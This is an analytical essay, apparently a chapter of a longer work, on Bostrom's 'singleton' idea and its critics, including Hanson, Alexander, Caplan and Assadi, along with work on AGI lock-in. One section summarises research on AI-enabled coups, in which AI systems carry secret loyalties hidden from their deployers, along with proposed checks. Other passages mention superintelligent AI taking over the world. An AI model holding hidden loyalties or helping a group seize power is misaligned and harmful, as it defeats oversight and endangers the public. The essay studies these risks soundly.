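Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by September 1998. When Yudkowsky mentioned Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology" on the Extropians' list that month, Bostrom replied that the phrase could mislead, and defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition". Only nature and its own standards limit what it does, and it could choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" within itself. A singleton could therefore control evolution but need not do so, and creating one would not by itself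 save Ruth's way of life.

That October, somebody asked the list how many posthumans there would be by the year 3000. Bostrom (1998) suggested that there might be only one at the highest level, and that it might contain vast numbers of minds. In November he was still looking for "a really good definition" of a singleton, but he was clear that it need not have a single mind or any particular aim. Its goal might be to let humans and posthumans live as they pleased, free from coercion.

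*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) gave the finished definition seven years later. It describes a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Both abilities matter for steering evolution, because control of taxes would let the agency pay for eudaemonic lives, and freedom from threats would let it keep paying when doing so slowed growth.

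A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach, because it would still have rivals. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. To keep control of evolution, a singleton on Earth would have to form before independent colonists left, or be able to bring them under its rule afterwards.

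Bostrom's definition covers very different arrangements. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or an upload that had taken over the world. The machine might only guarantee security and a few background conditions, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they would jointly count as an agency too. This possibility resembles the tracks of his earlier essay, but it doesn't require conquest.

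The least familiar possibility is a moral code that enforces itself. Its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, so once there are enough of them, even selfish agents want to join. Suppose an agent loses 5 a year in work by following the code, while an outsider loses 20 a year if all its trading partners are followers, and proportionally less if only some are. A selfish agent would then join once more than a quarter of its partners followed the code. If it could pretend to follow the code and go undetected half the time, that threshold would rise to a half.

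A code could protect eudaemonic lives in this way only if it required its followers to live such lives or support those who did. It would also have to punish followers who accepted tempting offers from outsiders, or those deals would gradually undermine it. Bostrom adds that the code counts as a singleton only if it directs people in enough detail to coordinate the whole society towards its goals. A rule against lying would not be enough, even if everybody obeyed it.

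Bostrom grouped these arrangements together because all of them can solve global coordination problems, and he thought evolution was only one such problem. A singleton could prevent arms races, which are costly even if nobody goes to war. It could stop colonists from using up the resources of space in Hanson's race to the stars. If it already existed when a person or state made a decisive technical breakthrough, it could keep them from seizing most of the world's wealth. Without a singleton already in place, the winner might become one anyway, on much worse terms for everyone else.

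In 1998 Bostrom defined the "singleton thesis" as the claim that a permanent singleton would form in the not too distant future. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), he also wrote that he suspected there might not be several independent competing agents after superintelligence arrived. His 2005 version of the thesis is only that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considered this more likely true than not, but called it an open question. This view may be one reason he did not forecast the disaster he described, since a singleton would make unchecked competition less likely to decide our descendants' nature. But a singleton could form too late, after consciousness or leisure had largely disappeared, or it could have no interest in protecting them.

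His main evidence is a historical trend towards larger organisations, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He also thinks that better surveillance, lie detection and artificial intelligence might make a singleton easier to create, while encryption might make some kinds harder. A catastrophe could persuade people they needed one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But the trend is weaker evidence than it first appears. The United Nations started with 51 members and now has 193, mostly because empires and federations broke up. Groups have also often united against a common enemy, and a singleton would have no outside enemy to hold it together.

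### Alexander's Gardener

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, reached a similar conclusion from more everyday examples. He borrows Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Moloch symbolizes competition in which everyone gives up something valuable to get ahead, but all end up worse off and in the same relative position. A reader's summary, *Notes on Moloch (ancient god of child sacrifice)*, lists Alexander's ten examples, which include arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes to attract business from one another.

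Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already destroyed everything people value. The first is spare resources, since people who have more than they need can be generous. The second is physical limits. For example, a slave owner who never let his slaves sleep would soon get less work out of them. The third is that firms need customers and politicians need voters, so both must give people some of what they want. The fourth is coordination, as when a government makes everyone obey the same rule.

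He expects technology to weaken the first three. With uploads, for example, cheap copying would use up spare resources, and Shulman's employers could start every copy from a rested state instead of letting their workers sleep. If unconscious agents did most of the buying and selling, firms would no longer need to please conscious beings. Coordination would then be the only restraint left. Technology can strengthen it, but might also help people coordinate for bad ends.

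Some political writers of the time wanted a strong ruler to shield a country from such pressures. Alexander replied that foreign civilisations without the same constraints would probably outcompete it, which is Bostrom's argument about selection among powers. He concluded that the only solution was to install "a Gardener over the entire universe", meaning a superintelligence that would act on human values. He had read *Superintelligence*, so his agreement with Bostrom is not independent support.

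Not all of Alexander's examples require such a powerful authority. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn 1,000 dollars a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, and if all the farms use one, each earns 700. Any farmer can then switch off his filter and earn 999, so the agreement is likely to collapse unless somebody enforces it. A local council could enforce it without fearing competition from other lakes, because a lake with filters is more profitable than one without. Competition between lakes would help to spread the rule.

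If protecting eudaemonic lives makes a society less productive as a whole, as Bostrom fears, societies that enforce this protection will lose ground to competitors that do not. Arms races and tax cuts are closer to this problem than the fish farms are, because a country that disarms or keeps its taxes high may lose out to others, and there is no council above them to make the others do the same.

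## Objections to the singleton and the alternatives proposed

Nobody could move away from a singleton that governed badly. Bostrom concedes this and lists what normally limits the harm a bad government can do. Rivals may overtake or invade a state that adopts a ruinous economic system, some of its people can emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to a neighbour that is doing better. None of this would help under a bad singleton, which might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every challenge from within.

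Opponents of ordinary world government make a similar case. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet", and that voter ignorance would be a worse problem than it already is in national democracies.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian government, which tries to control almost every part of life, could last for a thousand years. Past totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany fell in war, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes loosened their control after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors had less faith in the system.

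In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), Caplan explained why free countries make succession difficult for dictatorships. A dictatorship that isolates its future leaders falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it lets them see the outside world, they may lose their faith. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, spent a year at Columbia University and ten years as Soviet ambassador to Canada before he helped Mikhail Gorbachev plan his reforms. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could isolate everybody. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the great political danger.

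In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated the chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. In the chapter, the estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. Caplan warned that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider the possibility that "unification itself is the ...", though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

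80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* agrees that war, resistance and failed successions have usually brought totalitarian regimes down. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the same problem, gives it a lower priority than some other risks because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, starting with dominance over a large part of the world. This is reassuring about a tyrant who starts with one country, but much less so about a singleton that turns bad, since it would already have taken the first step.

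Deciding whether to support a singleton requires comparing the risk of tyranny with the risk from competition, which Bostrom does not estimate. If the two outcomes were equally bad and Caplan's 25 per cent were right, a singleton would be safer only if competition had more than a one in four chance of destroying what we value. But tyranny could be worse, because it could keep billions of conscious people in misery, while nobody suffers in Bostrom's uninhabited society. It could also be less bad, because even a tyranny that lasted a thousand years might end with nearly all of the future remaining.

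### Institutions that need no successors

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make an institution last far longer than a thousand years. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or better than people can.

Human institutions drift away from their founders' aims because founders die, their written instructions are ambiguous, and their successors disagree with them. An AI does not have to die, and its operators can store its goals in many places and compare the copies. If each copy of a symbol has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong after a century, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is about three in a trillion. The institution could apply old instructions to a new situation by restarting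 the original AI from storage, or running uploads of its founders, and asking what they would have wanted.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This assumes that people have learned to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they intend. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel has also used Bostrom's term "singleton" to define lock-in. If an AGI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in.

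The same technology could keep a good singleton from changing for the worse. Ruth, the insurance assessor, can rely on a subsidy for her hour with friends only if nobody will abolish it in a few centuries. So Bostrom cannot ask for a permanent protector and also expect the world to be able to replace it if its founders made a mistake.

A singleton could partly avoid this problem by locking in very little. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish the principle of human dignity, but lets parliament change most of the rest. A singleton could likewise guarantee that competition will never force minds to give up consciousness, while letting its citizens vote on taxes, schools and who governs them. The citizens could then correct most mistakes, but not a mistake about what consciousness is, because that mistake would be locked in with the guarantee.

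### Competition among the officials

A singleton also has to keep its own aims while its parts compete with one another. In the July 1998 dispute, Dan C. suggested that the future superintelligence would be "singular", so selection would not apply to it. Hanson was puzzled by the idea of a grand entity "with no replication or mutation in any parts", and asked whether it would use any form of modularity to deal with complexity. Anything that governs a world presumably has to divide the work, and some parts may then gain staff and influence at the expense of others. Bostrom's definition does not exclude such competition, since it allows a singleton to contain many independent minds.

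Suppose the singleton employs copied inspectors to find out which uploads are still conscious. Careful inspectors close 10 per cent fewer cases than careless ones, and every month their manager replaces the whole staff with new copies, in proportion to how many cases each type closed. If 99 per cent of the inspectors are careful at the start, most will be careless in less than four years, and the law will no longer be applied properly even though it has not changed.

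The singleton could stop copying inspectors according to a crude measure of success and instead return each one to the same saved state every month, as Shulman's superorganisms do with their workers, so that no type could become more common. But an inspector who forgets everything each month can't learn the new tricks that unconscious uploads use to pass as conscious. If the singleton updates the saved state, somebody must choose which lessons to include, and factions will compete to influence that choice.

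Large animals have a similar problem, because a cell that divides faster than its neighbours can become a cancer. Elephants have many more cells than people but do not get cancer more often, perhaps partly because they have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while people have one. Bodies therefore show that a system can suppress competition among its parts for decades, but not that it can do so for a million years. Bodies also benefit from past selection against bodies that failed, whereas a singleton would have to get its safeguards right without that history.

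### What the Sysop would have to do

Yudkowsky named his all-policing "Sysop" after the system operator who controls what users may do on a shared computer. Wilson, who treated the Sysop and Bostrom's singleton as the same thing, told the SL4 mailing list in 2004 that preventing minds from doing "nasty things to each other" would not be enough. Minds would still compete in other ways, Wilson argued, unless the Sysop isolated those with subjective experience from those without it.

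Wilson's criticism applies to the least intrusive singleton Bostrom describes, which only guarantees security and runs a few background services. Such a singleton would stop anyone from robbing Ruth or copying her without her consent, but a rival who never saw friends could still charge less and take all her clients. To protect her, the singleton would have to tax the rival or reserve some work and hardware for uploads like her. Either policy would be noticeable in daily life and would require the singleton to know who was conscious.

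### Hanson's fear of too little selection

Bostrom fears that competition will remove what we value. Hanson has come to fear almost the opposite, that the world has too little competition between cultures to stay healthy. He explained this view in his 2024 Quillette essay *Beware Cultural Drift*.

Cultures change constantly, partly at random, and Hanson thinks most unplanned changes to something that works will make it worse. A few centuries ago the world had many small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed the ones that had gone badly wrong. Today there are far fewer cultures, because trade, travel and the media have made countries more alike. Rich cultures rarely die, conditions change faster, and activists change customs on purpose. Hanson regards falling birth rates as a sign that the dominant culture is already drifting into habits that cannot last, and he expects insular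 groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace it eventually.

Suppose each of a hundred cultures changes one important custom every century, and 60 per cent of the changes are harmful. About 40 cultures will improve each century, and they can replace or teach the others. A single world culture has a 60 per cent chance of getting worse with each change, and it has no other culture to learn from.

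On his blog, Hanson has applied similar reasoning to world government. Firms, empires and large computer programs often become rigid with age until something newer replaces them, but nothing could replace a world government. He has also argued that such a government would have reason to forbid travel to other stars, because colonists out of its reach could change and return as rivals.

This is a serious objection to a singleton that lets things drift, since one that can no longer repair its computers will not protect anybody. But a singleton has no rivals, so it only has to keep working, not be as efficient as possible. Competition would also be an unreliable cure for the drift that matters most here. Although it would eliminate a culture that forgot how to grow food, it would reward one that stopped caring about consciousness if Bostrom's fears about fitness are right.

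Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might avoid stagnation by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within itself. He adds that it could even use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variations and keep the best, as long as this served its goals. The singleton could then let a hundred provinces try different ways of running a power grid, while forbidding them to gain an advantage by eliminating leisure. It would still need officials who could tell useful experiments from dangerous ones, and those officials could drift too.

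### Laws between the stars

A singleton that sends out colonists may create its own rivals. Émile Torres argued in 2018 that no central authority could keep the peace among distant colonies, because signals and police could not travel faster than light. If a colony 1,000 light years away rebelled, Earth would not hear of it for 1,000 years, and its forces would need at least another 1,000 to arrive.

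In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom answers that the singleton could build its colonisers to obey its basic laws wherever they go. Each colony would then police itself without orders from Earth. Error-correcting codes could preserve the laws, as they would the instruction aboard Shulman's Eudaimonian probes, and colonies could keep copies of the original AI to settle doubts about what the laws meant.

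This makes rebellion rare but probably not impossible. If the singleton settles a hundred billion stars, and each colony has a one-in-a-trillion chance of abandoning the laws in any given century, then on average one will do so every thousand years. How much that matters depends on whether it is easier to attack a star system or to defend one. If attack is easier, a single rebel colony could conquer its neighbours before help arrived. If defence is easier, nobody could force the rebels to obey, but they could spread only to unoccupied stars, and loyal colonists could already have left few of those.

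Even if this plan succeeded, a colony in another galaxy might wait millions of years for a reply from Earth, so the two could hardly make decisions together. They would belong to the same singleton only because they had the same values and laws.

### A more efficient alien

Selection among powers could resume if the singleton met another civilisation. Bostrom accepts that added bureaucracy would make some singletons inefficient, but he warns against assuming that a superintelligent machine would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human office. Caring for eudaemonic agents would also use resources. An alien power that devoted no resources to bureaucracy or eudaemonic agents might seem certain to win.

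Hagen answered this objection in his message to SL4, which Wilson quotes. He thought it highly unlikely that two civilisations would reach superintelligence at about the same time, so one would probably have had far longer to do research and build infrastructure before they met. Any efficiency lost by favouring eudaemonic agents "may well be completely irrelevant to the outcome".

The distances and times support him. If two civilisations begin to expand at random moments within the same billion years, the average gap between their starts is about 333 million years, and the chance that they start within a million years of each other is only about 0.2 per cent. If the singleton's ships travel at 98 per cent of the speed of light and the aliens' at 99 per cent, the singleton's ships need about a million years longer to cover 100 million light years. A typical head start is hundreds of times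 longer than that.

But Hagen's point implies only that giving up consciousness or leisure would seldom change the result. It does not mean that we will win, because the aliens are as likely to have the head start as we are. A civilisation might also have to survive more than one such meeting. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

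Wilson agreed that competition with aliens was not the main problem. He worried about competition among agents within a single civilisation, who would all start at about the same time and so could not count on a long lead.

### How a singleton might come to power

Bostrom also concedes that trying to create a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one nation or group used force while others still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

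In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a way to seize power that might not require a war between countries. People who seize power have always needed helpers, who can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, and their designers had made them loyal to one leader, nobody could refuse.

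Davidson and his co-authors also warn that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, even after a government has deployed the systems throughout its army. They add that a few people at a company or in a government might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or hacking. They recommend that developers train AI not to assist coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities among several institutions that can restrain one another.

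A coup in one country would not create a singleton unless the new rulers could also dominate everyone else. They might be able to if their country was far ahead in AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI abilities will start within ten years. Such growth could turn even a short lead into a decisive one.

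People who seize power this way are likely to be more ambitious and ruthless than most, and they might have little interest in Ruth's friendships. Caplan's 25 per cent may therefore be too low for a singleton that begins with a coup and too high for one that begins with a treaty. In his message of November 1998, Bostrom noted that Yudkowsky expected what came after superintelligence to take care of itself. Bostrom replied that several futures might be possible, and that which one we get might depend on what people choose beforehand.

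Believing Bostrom's conditional is also dangerous. Someone who is convinced that only a singleton can save the future, and that the first one will last forever, has a strong motive to create it before anyone else does. Assadi makes the more general point that trying to stop competition from eroding our values may increase other risks.

### Treaties, property and bargains

Assadi asks when competition would lead to an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an evolutionary future. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they usually won when the two fought over territory, and farming spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it.

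Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a defensive advantage strong enough to let each place ignore its competitors. Suppose a world government has a 40 per cent chance, coordination a 30 per cent chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 20 per cent chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. If competition always decides the future when they are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least that high. Assadi leaves open how bad such a future would be.

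A treaty that only limited copying would be a modest form of coordination. Suppose each country may run a million uploads. Wages could then stay above subsistence, and Ruth could keep her hour with friends. A country whose uploads never rested would still produce more than hers, but it could not use the extra income to make more workers, so the gap need not widen unless that country invested in better machines or weapons. The treaty would do less to protect consciousness, because a country could replace its conscious uploads with unconscious ones without exceeding the limit.

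Whether this treaty would be a singleton depends on whether countries could leave it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A treaty on copying with such a clause would not be a singleton, and it might not last. If no country could withdraw and inspectors could search every computer on Earth, it would be close to a singleton, even if it were called a treaty.

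Property in space might work better. Governments could divide up the stars before anyone reached them, and each owner could then live as it liked. An agreement alone would not be enough. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe between them, and England and France later ignored the division. But Forethought's essay points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. Eudaemonic owners who began with a tenth of the stars could still have a tenth a billion years later, however inefficient they were. (The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, so governments would first have to change the law.)

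The remaining nine-tenths might still contain no conscious being. Bargains could improve on this if the owners wanted different things. Suppose one group wants as much computing as possible, another wants conscious inhabitants, and each owns 100 stars. If keeping a star's inhabitants conscious uses 1 per cent of its output, the second group could give two stars to the first group if that group keeps everyone on all its stars conscious. The first group would have 102 stars and lose 1 per cent of their output, leaving it with about the output of 101. The second group would have two fewer stars, but all 200 would have conscious inhabitants.

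Either side might cheat once it had been paid. According to Assadi, the main obstacles to such agreements among rational agents are commitment problems and information that only one side has. He considers whether future technology could reduce them. The groups might jointly build an AI to enforce the bargain, but that AI would be a singleton if neither group could resist it. They might instead agree to payments in instalments that continue for as long as inspectors find conscious inhabitants. Each group would then comply out of self-interest, and they would not need an agency above them both.

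Self-enforcing norms might also make a singleton unnecessary. If enough traders dealt only with firms that could show they employed conscious minds, other firms would lose customers without government involvement. A norm about trade alone would be too narrow to count as a singleton, but it might protect consciousness while leaving people free to disagree about everything else.

### How much the definition covers

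Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its existence. Nothing meets this requirement if it is taken literally because, as Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) observes, no agency could prevent the end of the universe. Counting only threats from other agents easily fixes the problem.

The more serious complaint is that Bostrom defines "singleton" so broadly that his claim is nearly true by definition. If he meant only a world government, the claim would be much more informative, but self-enforcing norms and loyal colonists with no common ruler would be counterexamples.

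The possibility of secure property in space shows that the claim is not quite true by definition. A thousand owners with different values, each safe behind its own defences, would have no common policy and no agency at the highest level. If eudaemonic owners could live among them indefinitely, something other than a singleton would have protected them. Bostrom could reply that only a singleton could have divided the stars fairly, but the singleton could dissolve once the owners had moved in. He could also say that most of the stars might still go to waste, which is true, but a singleton that didn't care about consciousness would waste them too.

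Because the definition of a singleton is so broad, an objection to one kind may not apply to another. Caplan's estimate concerns a world with one country, so it doesn't apply to a moral code that has no police and no capital. Likewise, the fact that some singletons would be harmless is no defense of a world state. Anyone who wants to build a singleton has to say which kind, how it would come to power, and why its officials would still want to protect Ruth after the first few million copies.
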